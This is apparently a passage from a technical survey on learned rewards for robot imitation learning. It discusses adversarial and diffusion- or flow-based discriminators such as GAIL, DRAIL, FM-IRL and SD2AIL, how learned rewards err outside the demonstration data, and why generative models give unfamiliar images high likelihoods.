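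J = t/(1 − t)² · C

where t is the flow time, with noise at 0 and data at 1, and C is the covariance of the clean poses that could have produced the noisy one. If d is the direction of the latest change in the robot's joints, scaled to length one, the score is ‖J d‖². It is high when the joints change together in a way that is common among the training poses.

In the Gaussian peg example, movement along the approach scores 1.44 and sideways movement scores 0.01 at t = 0.75, the value Gao and colleagues chose after testing seven. These scores don't depend on where the arm is, because the exact estimate for Gaussian data is linear. The sign of d doesn't matter either, so moving towards the hole scores the same as moving away from it, as unordered poses contain no information about which came first.

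PFM-HR can tolerate these gaps because a separate tracking reward already compares the robot with a reference motion, and the pose score only multiplies that reward. Before training, the method calculates the score for every transition in the reference. If the robot's score is above the fifth percentile of those values, the tracking reward stays the same. Below that, the multiplier gradually falls, reaching 0.61 at the first percentile. An odd movement that the model scores highly therefore can't earn more than its tracking reward.

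Gao and colleagues added the score to BeyondMimic, an existing system for training humanoids to track motions. On four dynamic skills, the robot needed 15 to 31 per cent less simulated practice to reach an 80 per cent success rate. A backflip took 310 million simulation steps instead of 443 million. The policies also worked on a physical robot. An older prior, which estimates how far each pose is from the training poses, gave much of the same improvement, reducing the backflip to 319 million steps. The experiments show that a frozen generative model can speed up learning when a reward already specifies the motion, which is easier than replacing that reward.

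### Rewards for recorded data

All the methods above let the agent practise, but Chen and colleagues use only recorded data. They infer action values from the slope of a diffusion policy's log-density. Besides matching that slope, they require each expert action to have a higher value than slightly altered versions of it, by a set margin. They apply this requirement only to nearby actions, so that a different but equally good route can keep a high value.

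They report that on maze, kitchen, robot-hand and block-pushing tasks, training was two to three times faster than with the fastest competing methods in most settings, and the recovered rewards were at least as good. Training is faster because they train each component once, without an agent learning in between.

Qu and colleagues use recorded data too, but their reward is a distance between embeddings instead of a network's error. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes to summarise its input. Their method has one expert episode, containing states but no actions, and a larger set of mixed recordings. Most of these are worse than the expert, and none has a label. They train a diffusion planner on the mixed recordings and use its encoder to turn short stretches of behaviour into embeddings. The reward for an embedding z is

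r(z) = −log(1 + (1/m) Σⱼ ‖z − zⱼ‖)

where the sum runs over the m nearest expert embeddings. The paper's own equation leaves out the minus sign, but its stated goal of making behaviour more like the expert's requires it.

The formula comes from nearest-neighbour density estimation. If m expert points lie within a distance R of z, the expert density there is roughly m divided by the product of the total number of expert points and the volume of a ball of radius R. In n dimensions that volume is proportional to Rⁿ, so the negative log-density is n log R plus a constant. The average of this quantity over the agent's behaviour estimates the cross-entropy between the agent and the expert. Qu and colleagues average over several neighbours, drop the exponent n, and add 1 inside the logarithm to prevent extreme values. After these changes, the reward is no longer an exact log-density, even if the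 embeddings are good.

The logarithm keeps rewards distinguishable at long range, which helps when most of the recordings are far from the expert. Distances of 1, 10 and 100 give rewards of −0.69, −2.40 and −4.62. Halving the distance from 100 to 50 raises the reward by 0.68, slightly more than the 0.61 gained by halving it from 10 to 5. With a reward of exp(−distance), distances of 100 and 50 would both give practically zero.

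On its own, cross-entropy favours the densest expert behaviour, as a likelihood reward does. Here, however, the reward only labels behaviour in the mixed recordings, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on them. Qu and colleagues report that the method matched or outperformed earlier offline methods on several walking and manipulation benchmarks. The encoder scores only recordings from its own training set, so those results don't test how well the reward would work for an agent that practises. A practising arm would soon produce movements that the encoder had never processed.

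## Classifiers built from a generative model and retrained during learning

Adversarial methods use the arm's movements during practice as training examples for the discriminator, so the reward changes as the arm learns. Several recent methods build the discriminator from a diffusion or flow-matching model, so a denoising loss or flow-matching distance still sets the reward.

### GAIL's training loop

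*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* starts from the result that, if inverse reinforcement learning places no restriction on the reward function, an agent trained on the recovered reward with an entropy bonus has the same occupancy measure as the expert. In the proof, each state-action pair has its own reward, set so that the agent gains nothing by visiting the pair more or less often than the expert does.

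Exact matching isn't practical with fifty recordings. They omit nearly every position and command the operator could have produced, and the arm would have to avoid all of these. Ho and Ermon therefore added a penalty on the reward function, chosen so that finding the reward becomes a classification problem. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the method records its state-action pairs.
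2. The discriminator takes a training step to separate these pairs from the expert's.
3. The policy takes a step towards higher reward, with a limit on how much its action probabilities can change.

The limit protects the policy from noisy gradient estimates. It also suits a reward that Ho and Ermon describe as local, meaning that it shows the agent how to improve on its current behaviour.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the larger simulated robots, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On the humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL needed a lot of practice in simulation, about as much as it took to train the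 expert from the task's own reward.

In the original paper, D is high for the agent's behaviour, and log D is a cost to minimise. If D instead means the probability that a pair came from the expert, the equivalent reward is −log(1 − D). The formulas below use the second convention.

### Keeping the energy separate from the agent's density

An ordinary discriminator learns the ratio between the expert's and the agent's densities, so it has to learn a new ratio each time the policy changes. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, removed this dependence for cases where the agent's density q(τ) over whole paths τ is known. Their discriminator is

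D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), with p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z

The network learns the energy c and the constant Z, while the method fills in q from the policy. The reward is then

log D − log(1 − D) = −c(τ) − log Z − log q(τ)

The average of this reward over the agent's paths is the negative average energy plus the entropy of the paths, minus log Z. This is the maximum-entropy objective with a weight of 1 on the entropy term. Finn and colleagues proved that training this discriminator is equivalent to guided cost learning, an existing method for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is an estimate of the normalising constant, calculated from both the expert's and the agent's paths.

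In the three-state example, an ordinary discriminator has to learn the ratios 0.625, 3 and 2, then learn new ones after the next policy update. A discriminator that is given q only has to learn the expert's shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, which stay correct whatever the agent does. Finn and colleagues suggest this could make training much more stable.

For whole paths, the ratio p/q doesn't require a model of the environment, because the expert and the agent have the same transition probabilities, which cancel. For single state-action pairs, q would be the agent's occupancy measure, which isn't available in closed form. The discriminators built from diffusion and flow models don't use a known q.

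### Diffusion losses inside the discriminator

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DiffAIL*, kept GAIL's loop but replaced the discriminator with a diffusion model of state-action pairs. If L(x) is the squared error in predicting the noise added to a pair x, their discriminator is

D(x) = exp(−L(x))

An error of zero gives D = 1, and a large error gives D near 0. The reward is −log(1 − D), averaged over all noise levels.

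The expert part of the discriminator's objective is the average of log D, which is −L, so maximising it is ordinary diffusion training. Maximising the agent part, the average of log(1 − exp(−L)), raises the loss on the agent's behaviour. The derivative of this term with respect to L is 1/(exp(L) − 1), which is 9.5 when the loss is 0.1 and 0.05 when the loss is 3. The effect is therefore strongest on agent behaviour that the model denoises well, which is where a frozen denoising loss would give the highest reward.

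If the network could produce any loss at any point, the two parts would balance at

L(x) = log(1 + ρ_agent(x)/ρ_expert(x))

When the agent matches the expert, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, for every pair. It would be the same for the operator's most common position and for a rare one. So although it started as an ordinary denoising loss, it would no longer give any information about the expert's density.

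Wang and colleagues trained agents from one demonstration with five random seeds and reported the best performance during training.

| Robot | Expert | GAIL | Coupled flows | DiffAIL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 3,402 | 2,916 | 3,235 | 3,382 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | 4,383 | 4,977 | 5,362 |
| Ant | 4,228 | 4,530 | 4,222 | 5,143 |
| Walker2d | 6,717 | 1,943 | 5,040 | 6,292 |

DiffAIL scored highest of the three imitators in the table on every robot. On HalfCheetah and Ant, its return was about a fifth higher than the expert's. That is useful if the goal is to run well, but it isn't closer imitation, because an exact copy would match the expert's return. Choosing the best checkpoint also requires the true return, which someone with only demonstrations can't measure.

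#### Adding a label

The formula D = exp(−L) works only if the loss is on a particular scale. Suppose the arm's state and command together have 20 coordinates, and the network's squared error averages 0.1 in each. The total loss is then 2, so D is only 0.14, even if no model could predict the noise better. D reaches 0.5 only if the total loss falls to 0.69.

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced DRAIL, which avoids this problem by giving the diffusion model a label. They were motivated by the instability of GAIL's training. To score a pair, DRAIL runs the same network twice, once with the label "expert" and once with the label "agent". This gives two losses, and the discriminator is

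D(x) = sigmoid(L_agent(x) − L_expert(x))

If both losses are 2, D is 0.5. Any part of the error that doesn't depend on the label cancels out, including noise that no model could predict.

If each label had its own well-trained diffusion model and each loss used the weights of the likelihood bound, the difference between the losses would approximate log ρ_expert − log ρ_agent. DRAIL instead trains both labels on the classification error, so every expert pair and every agent pair passes through the network under both labels. The coupled flows of Freund and colleagues needed the same kind of joint training.

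Lai and colleagues report that DRAIL can learn from less expert data than the methods they compared it with. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024), which learns from demonstrations without actions, also uses expert and agent labels because it found that a policy can exploit a frozen diffusion model.

Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, applied DRAIL's discriminator to transitions between states. They trained a humanoid and a four-legged robot in simulation to walk and reach for targets, then ran the four-legged robot's policies on the physical robot. Judging by eye, they thought the motions were generally closer to the recordings than those from an ordinary discriminator.

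### FM-IRL step by step

*FM-IRL* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the diffusion model with a flow-matching model. It uses a separate, simpler network as the policy, because training a flow model directly as a policy requires passing gradients through every step of its differential equation. In the paper's maze task, three methods that did this failed to learn a workable policy even with the true reward, and the best briefly reached a success rate of about 0.33.

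The flow model learns the joint distribution of states and actions. Its input is a noisy state-action pair, a flow time t and a label. The method mixes each pair x with noise x₀ as before, giving x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x, and calculates one flow-matching distance for each label:

d_expert(x) = E‖v(x_t, t, expert) − (x − x₀)‖²

d_agent(x) = E‖v(x_t, t, agent) − (x − x₀)‖²

A softmax turns these flow-matching distances into a probability:

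D(x) = exp(−d_expert) / (exp(−d_expert) + exp(−d_agent))

The denominator is the same in D and 1 − D, so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

D / (1 − D) = exp(d_agent − d_expert)

The reward is the log of this ratio:

r(x) = log D − log(1 − D) = d_agent(x) − d_expert(x)

Suppose the arm makes a movement with an expert distance of 1.2 and an agent distance of 3.0. Then D is 0.86 and the reward is 1.8. As the arm learns to make this movement as often as the operator does, retraining might lower the agent distance to 1.2. The reward would then be zero, although the movement is as expert-like as before.

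After the policy has trained on these rewards, the method updates the flow model on the expert's data and the agent's latest behaviour. The training objective printed in the paper is

minimise E_expert[log(1 − D)] + E_agent[log D]

This loss pushes D in the right direction on both sets of data, but it has no finite minimum, because log(1 − D) falls without limit as D approaches 1. The paper's background section gives the usual classification objective, which maximises E_expert[log D] + E_agent[log(1 − D)]. At its optimum, d_agent − d_expert equals the log-ratio reward.

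Wan and colleagues average 100 draws to calculate each distance for the reward, but allow a single draw when training the discriminator. One draw gives an unbiased estimate of the distance but a biased estimate of the classification loss, because the loss isn't linear in the distance. They say their method is more efficient than DRAIL because flow models need fewer steps to generate samples, but calculating the reward doesn't require generating any. With 100 draws for each of two labels, the reward takes 200 network evaluations per pair, compared with two for DRAIL if it uses one draw per label.

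The table uses the same convention for every method. A higher D means more like the expert, and a higher reward is better.

| Method | D in the original paper | Discriminator D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | High for the agent | Output of an ordinary network | −log(1 − D) |
| Finn and colleagues | High for the expert | p/(p + q), with p = exp(−c)/Z | −c − log Z − log q |
| DiffAIL | High for the expert | exp(−L) | −log(1 − exp(−L)), averaged over noise levels |
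| DRAIL | High for the expert | sigmoid(L_agent − L_expert) | L_agent − L_expert |
| Stępień and colleagues | High for the expert | sigmoid(L_agent − L_expert) | log(1 + exp(L_agent − L_expert)) |
| FM-IRL | High for the expert | sigmoid(d_agent − d_expert) | d_agent − d_expert |

#### Results on six tasks

Wan and colleagues compared FM-IRL with DRAIL, GAIL, AIRL and two variants of GAIL: VAIL, which limits how much information the discriminator can use, and WAIL, which uses the Wasserstein distance. They also trained a diffusion policy and a flow policy to copy the expert's actions. The table gives success rates for the first four tasks and average returns for the two walking robots, each over four random seeds.

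| Task | FM-IRL | DRAIL | Best other adversarial method | Diffusion clone | Flow clone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant-goal | 0.823 | 0.714 | 0.766 (VAIL) | 0.821 | 0.833 |
| Maze2d | 0.873 | 0.778 | 0.824 (AIRL) | 0.562 | 0.542 |
| Hand-rotate | 0.979 | 0.778 | 0.932 (GAIL) | 0.907 | 0.903 |
| Fetch-pick | 0.998 | 0.705 | 0.854 (VAIL) | 0.830 | 0.546 |
| Hopper | 3,359 | 3,183 | 2,922 (GAIL) | 1,433 | 1,950 |
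| Walker2d | 4,164 | 3,123 | 1,729 (WAIL) | 2,204 | 2,385 |

FM-IRL had the highest score on every task except Ant-goal, in which a four-legged robot walks to a target. The difference between its score and the highest score on that task is smaller than the variation between seeds. Wan and colleagues explain that the demonstrations already cover the simple route to the target, so practice adds little.

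The comparison with DRAIL is less certain than it looks from the averages. In Fetch-pick, where an arm has to lift a block and place it at a target, DRAIL's standard deviation was 0.354, which a single failed run out of four could produce. FM-IRL was far more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.002, but four seeds are too few to measure how often DRAIL fails.

The experiment also changes more than the discriminator, since FM-IRL adds a penalty that keeps the policy near actions generated by the flow model. DiffAIL isn't among the baselines. AIRL scored 8 on Hopper and −5 on Walker2d, which suggests that its agents fell almost immediately. AIRL calculates its reward from D in the same way as FM-IRL and DRAIL, so the reward formula alone can't explain its failure.

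#### More noise and worse experts

In Hand-rotate, a robot hand turns a cube to a target orientation. Wan and colleagues added more noise to the starting and target positions than the demonstrations had. FM-IRL had the highest success rate at every noise level they tried, up to 2.25 times the original noise. Its success rate stayed above 0.95 with up to 1.5 times the original noise, while that of the cloned policies fell from about 0.91 to nearly 0.82. GAIL's success rate fell from about 0.91 to nearly 0.5 with a little extra noise.

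The paper shows these results as learning curves at each noise level. This suggests that FM-IRL and GAIL trained under the new conditions, which the cloned policies couldn't do. If so, the test shows that FM-IRL's reward remains useful for training somewhat beyond the demonstrations, but not how a finished policy would handle new conditions.

They also trained agents on Walker2d with experts of different quality.

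| Expert's return | Diffusion clone | Flow clone | FM-IRL |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 265 | 247 | 218 | 99 |
| 1,966 | 1,270 | 1,342 | 2,093 |
| 2,662 | 1,710 | 1,579 | 2,618 |
| 4,654 | 1,815 | 1,747 | 4,061 |
| 5,357 | 2,091 | 2,014 | 4,287 |

With the worst expert, FM-IRL did worse than either clone. Wan and colleagues say it couldn't infer a meaningful reward from such poor data, so its practice was largely pointless. A faithful copy of this expert would have scored about 265, so copying it too closely doesn't explain the result.

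In the other four rows, FM-IRL came much closer to the expert than the clones did. It beat the expert only in the second row, by 128 points with a standard deviation of 312, although the paper says it also did so in the third. There is no reason to expect a method that matches distributions to beat the expert, since the demonstrations don't show which parts of the behaviour to improve.

### Generating more expert data

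A diffusion model can also generate new state-action pairs, but DiffAIL doesn't use this ability. *SD2AIL* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adds generated pairs to the expert data. Its discriminator, D, averages exp(−L) over ten noise levels, and the reward is −log(1 − D). A generated pair counts as a pseudo-expert example if its D is above the current average D for the real demonstrations. Each discriminator update uses seven pseudo-expert pairs for every real one.

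The method also samples expert and pseudo-expert pairs with a low D more often, because the discriminator still makes large errors on them. It weights the discriminator's loss to correct for this uneven sampling.

With one demonstration, SD2AIL reached a maximum return of 3,441 on Hopper, 5,885 on HalfCheetah, 5,743 on Walker2d and 5,345 on Ant. Li and colleagues report that it learned faster than DiffAIL and did better on every robot except Ant, where the two were similar. However, Wang and colleagues had earlier reported a best return of 6,292 for DiffAIL on Walker2d, which is higher than SD2AIL's 5,743. SD2AIL leads there only when compared with the lower DiffAIL result that Li and colleagues report.

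On Walker2d, the pseudo-expert data alone gave a peak return of 4,557, and the new sampling method alone gave 4,907. Both beat DiffAIL in that experiment, so the improvement didn't come only from having more data.

Because seven-eighths of the expert examples come from the model, its mistakes can reinforce themselves. If the model gives a high D to an impossible arm position, it can generate that position, accept it and then learn to treat it as expert behaviour. The average score of the real data sets a lower limit on accepted scores, but the same model assigns all the scores.

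Li and colleagues checked the generated Hopper data with a separate network, taken from an agent trained on the task. They used this network to compute features of real and generated pairs, then compared the features using the Fréchet distance, which is lower for more similar distributions. The distance was 85 for the generated data and 305 for a random policy. The generated data were much closer to the expert data than random behaviour was, but a random policy is an easy baseline to beat.

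They also measured the correlation between learned and true returns. On Hopper it was 0.90 for SD2AIL and 0.77 for DiffAIL, and on Walker2d it was 0.92 and 0.81. The differences were smaller on the other two robots.

### The costs of retraining

Retraining the discriminator changes the reward, so the policy's estimates of future reward, which come partly from older versions of the discriminator, can be out of date before the agent has finished learning them. The learned reward is also a poor measure of progress. In FM-IRL, it can fall to zero either because the agent has matched the expert or because the discriminator has changed.

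Methods that reuse old data add another mismatch. DiffAIL draws its agent examples from a store of past behaviour. Suppose half of that store comes from early policies that never reached the expert's states, and the other half matches the expert data exactly. In the expert's states, the stored density is half the expert's, so the log-ratio of expert to stored density is log 2 instead of zero. Keeping old failures helps the discriminator continue to distinguish them from expert data, but its output is no longer the ratio for the current policy.

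#### Saturation

A discriminator saturates when it separates the two sets of data almost perfectly. If the operator's hand has a slight tremor and the arm's motor doesn't, the discriminator may separate the data by the tremor alone. The reward is then a poor measure of whether the arm is bringing the peg closer to the hole. AMP's discriminator saturated when Diwan and colleagues retrained it against a paused policy.

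The formula that converts D to a reward affects how much the reward changes when the arm improves. Suppose an improvement raises log D − log(1 − D) from −10 to −9. GAIL's reward rises by only 0.00008, while the reward in DRAIL and FM-IRL rises by 1. Small improvements therefore still change the DRAIL and FM-IRL reward noticeably, but that reward can also become very large. If the two sets of training examples don't overlap, the discriminator can keep lowering its loss by making its outputs more extreme, without learning more about which movements are better.

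#### Losing the likelihood

The classification loss in DRAIL and FM-IRL depends only on the difference between the two label-conditioned losses. If training raised both losses by 5 at some position, D and the reward would stay the same. But the model would fit that position less well under either label, and if the denoising loss bounds the negative log-likelihood, that bound would be much worse.

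A network can therefore become a better discriminator while becoming a worse generative model. The algorithm printed in *FM-IRL* updates the flow model through the discriminator's loss, even though Wan and colleagues also use that model to generate expert-like actions. SD2AIL has a similar conflict because it generates data with a model that it also trains to classify. Adding the standard denoising or flow-matching loss on expert data would help preserve the generative model, but the optimum of the combined loss might no longer give the exact density ratio.

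#### A reward that disappears after a perfect match

If a discriminator is saved after the agent matches the expert perfectly, its reward, like any log-ratio reward, gives a new arm no guidance within the expert's behaviour. Elsewhere, the reward depends on how the discriminator generalises and on anything it retains from training on earlier failures. Saving only FM-IRL's expert distance wouldn't reliably solve this, because training constrains the difference between the expert and agent distances, not the value of the expert distance itself.

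For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't count GAIL as a full method of inverse reinforcement learning. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) also notes that GAIL focuses on the policy and that the original paper doesn't analyse the learned reward.

Finn and colleagues' discriminator can keep a reusable reward. In the three-state example, its log-ratio becomes zero in every state once the agent matches the expert, but its energy still contains the proportions 50, 30 and 20. A new agent could train on that energy if it also had the full entropy term.

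AIRL uses a similar structure for individual steps. As Wan and colleagues set out, its discriminator is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π_agent(a|s)), with f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

When the agent matches the expert perfectly, D is 0.5, so f equals log π_expert(a|s). Under the maximum-entropy conditions described earlier, with λ equal to 1, this log-probability is the task reward plus a shaping term. AIRL can then keep g as an estimate of the reward and discard h. DRAIL and FM-IRL use AIRL's conversion from D to reward, but their discriminators don't separate the expert's part from the agent's in this way.

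### Correcting a flow model with the same ratio

The log-ratio can also improve the generative model itself. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used it to correct flow models that generate images. They trained a discriminator to separate real images from those generated by the original model, then froze it and used its log-ratio as the reward for further training.

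A frozen ratio works in this case because the method also penalises the new model for moving away from the original one. Let q be the distribution of real images, p_base the original model's distribution and p the new model's. With the reward and penalty at equal weight, the objective is

E_p[log q − log p_base] − KL(p ‖ p_base) = −KL(p ‖ q)

The original model's density cancels, so the best new model matches the real images. The penalty includes the new model's entropy, which stops that model from producing only the highest-reward images. In imitation learning, the discriminator has to keep estimating the current agent's density because there is no fixed reference model.

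On an image model called SiT, the correction lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares features of generated and real images, from 9.38 to 2.62 (lower is better). When the original model already used guidance, a common way to improve image quality during generation, the gains were smaller, and the distance rose slightly for SiT and one other model.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues also trained another flow model to copy a corrected one. After more than 900,000 training steps and 50 million generated images, the copy was still worse than the corrected model. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning on the model's own output corrects errors that ordinary flow matching has difficulty removing.

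The results depended on the reward's weight, λ. The best new model has a density proportional to p_base · (q/p_base)^λ, where p_base is the density of the original model and q is the density of the real data. At λ = 10, an image twice as common in the real data as in the original model's output has its density multiplied by 1,024 before normalisation. Image quality improved up to a weight of 5 to 10, then declined, and by 40 the variety of images had collapsed. On a model called REPA, training collapsed even at 10 unless the discriminator had a penalty on how sharply its output changed around real images.

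The choice of discriminator also affected the results. A simple classifier on the frozen features of a pretrained image network gave the best results. A discriminator trained from scratch gave the worst results of the four designs tested, even though it separated real and generated images with 95 per cent accuracy. It had probably learned differences that helped it classify the images but had little to do with image quality.

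## What the learned reward says outside the expert data

Training constrains a reward model only where it has examples. When a method fits a model to the fifty demonstrations, it averages the loss over the operator's movements. Two networks with the same outputs on those movements have the same loss, even if their outputs are very different for an arm folded up behind its own base. Each network still outputs a number for that position, which depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and how the network happens to generalise.

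Blondé and colleagues describe this for a network that learns to predict the output of a frozen random one. Training lowers the prediction error on the examples and leaves it "largely unconstrained" elsewhere. A density model's density must also integrate to one, but this limits only the total. Suppose the expert data fill a region in 20 dimensions, and the model has a false peak a tenth as wide in every direction. The peak takes up 10⁻²⁰ of the region's volume, so even at a million times the expert's density, it would contain only 10⁻¹⁴ of the total probability. Retraining the reward on the agent's behaviour adds examples only in places the agent has already been.

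### The density-ratio bound

Let e(x) be the size of the reward misestimation at x, the gap between the learned reward and the quantity it is meant to estimate. Its average over the agent's visits is

E_agent[e] = E_expert[(ρ_agent/ρ_expert) · e] ≤ C · E_expert[e]

where C is the largest ratio of the agent's density to the expert's. With an average error of 0.01 on the expert's behaviour and C = 50, the average error on the agent's behaviour is at most 0.5. Over a whole run with γ = 0.99, that could shift the return by 50.

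The error can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose the operator spends 0.1 per cent of the time in one region, and the reward is wrong by 10 there and exact everywhere else. The reward's average error on the demonstrations is 0.01. If the arm spends 5 per cent of its time in that region, the reward's average error on the arm's behaviour is 0.5. Testing the reward on held-out demonstrations would not reveal this larger error, because the average error on them would also be 0.01.

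C grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A ratio of 1.2 in each of 20 independent coordinates gives about 38 overall. C can be infinite even when the agent and the expert have the same support. Suppose the operator's sideways positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the arm's follow one with a standard deviation of 1.1 mm. The ratio is about 8 at 5 mm from their shared center and over 5,000 at 10 mm, and it grows without bound.

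Outside the support of the expert's distribution, the expert's density is zero, so C is infinite and the bound gives no information. The learned reward may still be useful there, but accuracy on the demonstrations is not evidence that it is. If the reward is a log-density, its correct value there is minus infinity, so every finite output is an error. In practice, the output needs to be low enough compared with the scores for expert behaviour.

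### False high, flat and false low scores

A reward can fail outside the expert data in three ways:

- **A false high score** rewards bad behaviour. An arm that rests motionless beside the hole might earn more than one that inserts the peg.
- **A flat score** gives no direction. If the arm is half a metre from every demonstrated position and all its possible movements earn the same, it can't learn which of them leads back.
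- **A false low score** penalises good behaviour that the expert didn't happen to show. The arm might approach the hole from behind, which works just as well, but the operator never did it.

A low score for a new route is correct if the arm should match the operator's distribution, but wrong if the aim is to insert the peg. Recoveries are a common example, because an operator who never drifts doesn't demonstrate how to correct drift.

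| Reward | Typical errors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | False high for still or simple behaviour; false low for good behaviour in unfamiliar scenes | The score depends on how predictable the input is |
| Denoising loss or flow-matching distance | False high for inputs that are easy to denoise | The network can remove noise well from things it never trained on |
| Energy | Flat far from the data with narrow noise; false high between separate groups of data with wide noise | Narrow noise leaves most of the space untrained, and wide noise blurs the groups together |
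| Frozen novelty detector | False low for anything new | It has no way to tell new from bad |
| Retrained discriminator | Flat when it separates the two data sets perfectly; false low for new but good behaviour | All its examples of undemonstrated behaviour have the label "agent" |
| Distance to expert data | False low for good behaviour far away; false high for harmful behaviour nearby | The distance may not reflect what matters for the task |

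These are tendencies, and any of these rewards can produce all three errors.

VIPER's experiments include a likely case of a flat score. Escontrela and colleagues compared VIPER with two versions of AMP, the adversarial method, one with a discriminator trained on expert videos of a single task and the other with a discriminator trained on videos of all the tasks. Agents with the multi-task discriminator did far worse. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that this discriminator may have classified every frame of the current task as the agent's, so the reward barely changed with behaviour. Density ratios have a similar problem with recorded data. Qu and colleagues note that when the recordings overlap little with the expert's behaviour, matching the two distributions gives a sparse or undefined signal.

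A frozen novelty detector is the simplest way to give unfamiliar behaviour a low score. *From Novelty to Imitation* (Chaudhary and Behera, 2025) turns the novelty bonus from random network distillation into a penalty. It trains the predictor only on expert transitions and uses the negative prediction error as the reward for recorded data. It reports results competitive with methods that use the task's own rewards. It treats a large error as a sign of "novel or suboptimal transitions", but a novel transition need not be bad.

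They also offer a theorem that the average error is larger on a broad data set than on expert data. It assumes that the error is larger on some of the unfamiliar data, which is close to its conclusion. The proof then treats the rest of the unfamiliar data as if its error were at least as large, which doesn't follow. Suppose the expert error is 0.01, a tenth of the unfamiliar transitions have an error of 0.05, and the others have none. The average over the unfamiliar transitions is then 0.005, half the expert error. Such a small error on untrained transitions may be unlikely, but the theorem's assumptions allow it. Even a correct result about averages wouldn't rule out high rewards for particular bad transitions.

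Blondé and colleagues argue that such detectors fall short in practice because they learn only from positive examples and never from the agent's mistakes.

### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihoods than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether a likelihood model gives low scores to images unlike its training data, as one might expect. They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then used it to score photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN.

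Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a more likely image. The model's test photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. If the reward were the natural log-likelihood, it would be about 2,290 higher for a house number than for a photograph of the kind the model trained on.

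The same thing happened with a model of clothing images, which gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothes, and with models of faces and of a wider range of photographs. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images, behaved the same way. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the animals and vehicles a higher likelihood than house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

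#### Competing explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues found that the two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them, so they describe the house numbers as sitting "inside of" the other distribution. For a restricted type of flow, an approximate calculation predicts a higher likelihood for the less varied images regardless of the flow's learned weights. Reducing the contrast of either collection also raised its likelihood. Similarly, if a robot arm operator's 20 coordinates each follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward is the exact log-density, an arm with the same average pose but half the standard deviation in each coordinate receives 7.5 more reward per step on average.

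*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) attributes the problem to the difference between probable and typical inputs, as in the example of the biased coin. In a 3,072-dimensional standard bell curve, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 standard deviations away from it. The paper therefore proposes testing whether a likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. The test caught the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases.

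*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses an exact formula from earlier work. If P is the training distribution, Q the unfamiliar one and p the model, then

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P)

A model that fits its training data perfectly, so that KL(P ‖ p) = 0, still gives unfamiliar data a higher average likelihood if their entropy is lower than the training data's by more than KL(Q ‖ p). In the three-state example, the agent that stays in the first state has KL(Q ‖ p) = 0.69 and H(Q) = 0, while the expert's entropy is 1.03. Staying put therefore beats matching the expert by 1.03 − 0.69 = 0.34. The missing entropy term and the high likelihood of unfamiliar images are thus two forms of the same problem.

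Kim and Yoon confirmed the role of entropy by adding random noise to the house-number images. A small amount was enough for Glow's likelihood to separate them almost perfectly from its training data. They also replaced each image with pure noise, using stronger noise for images that a separate network found less similar to the training data. Glow's likelihood separated these about as well, so the content of each image mattered only because it determined the amount of noise.

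*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found a related pattern for individual images, with more complex images receiving lower likelihoods. Correcting the likelihood with an estimate of complexity made it a good detector of unfamiliar images. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) instead attributes the failure to the architecture. It shows that flows reach high likelihoods by learning generic image features and correlations between nearby pixels, which house numbers share with photographs of animals.

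These explanations are partly compatible, but they differ on whether a better model would solve the problem. That depends on whether the unfamiliar inputs lie inside the training distribution's support. A perfect model would give zero density to inputs outside the support, so a high likelihood there must be a modelling error. Within the support, even a perfect model can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. For the arm, hovering above the hole is part of the operator's behaviour, so a perfect likelihood model could still score it too highly. Folding the arm behind its base is not part of that behaviour, so a high score for it would be a modelling error.

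#### Diffusion and flow-matching models

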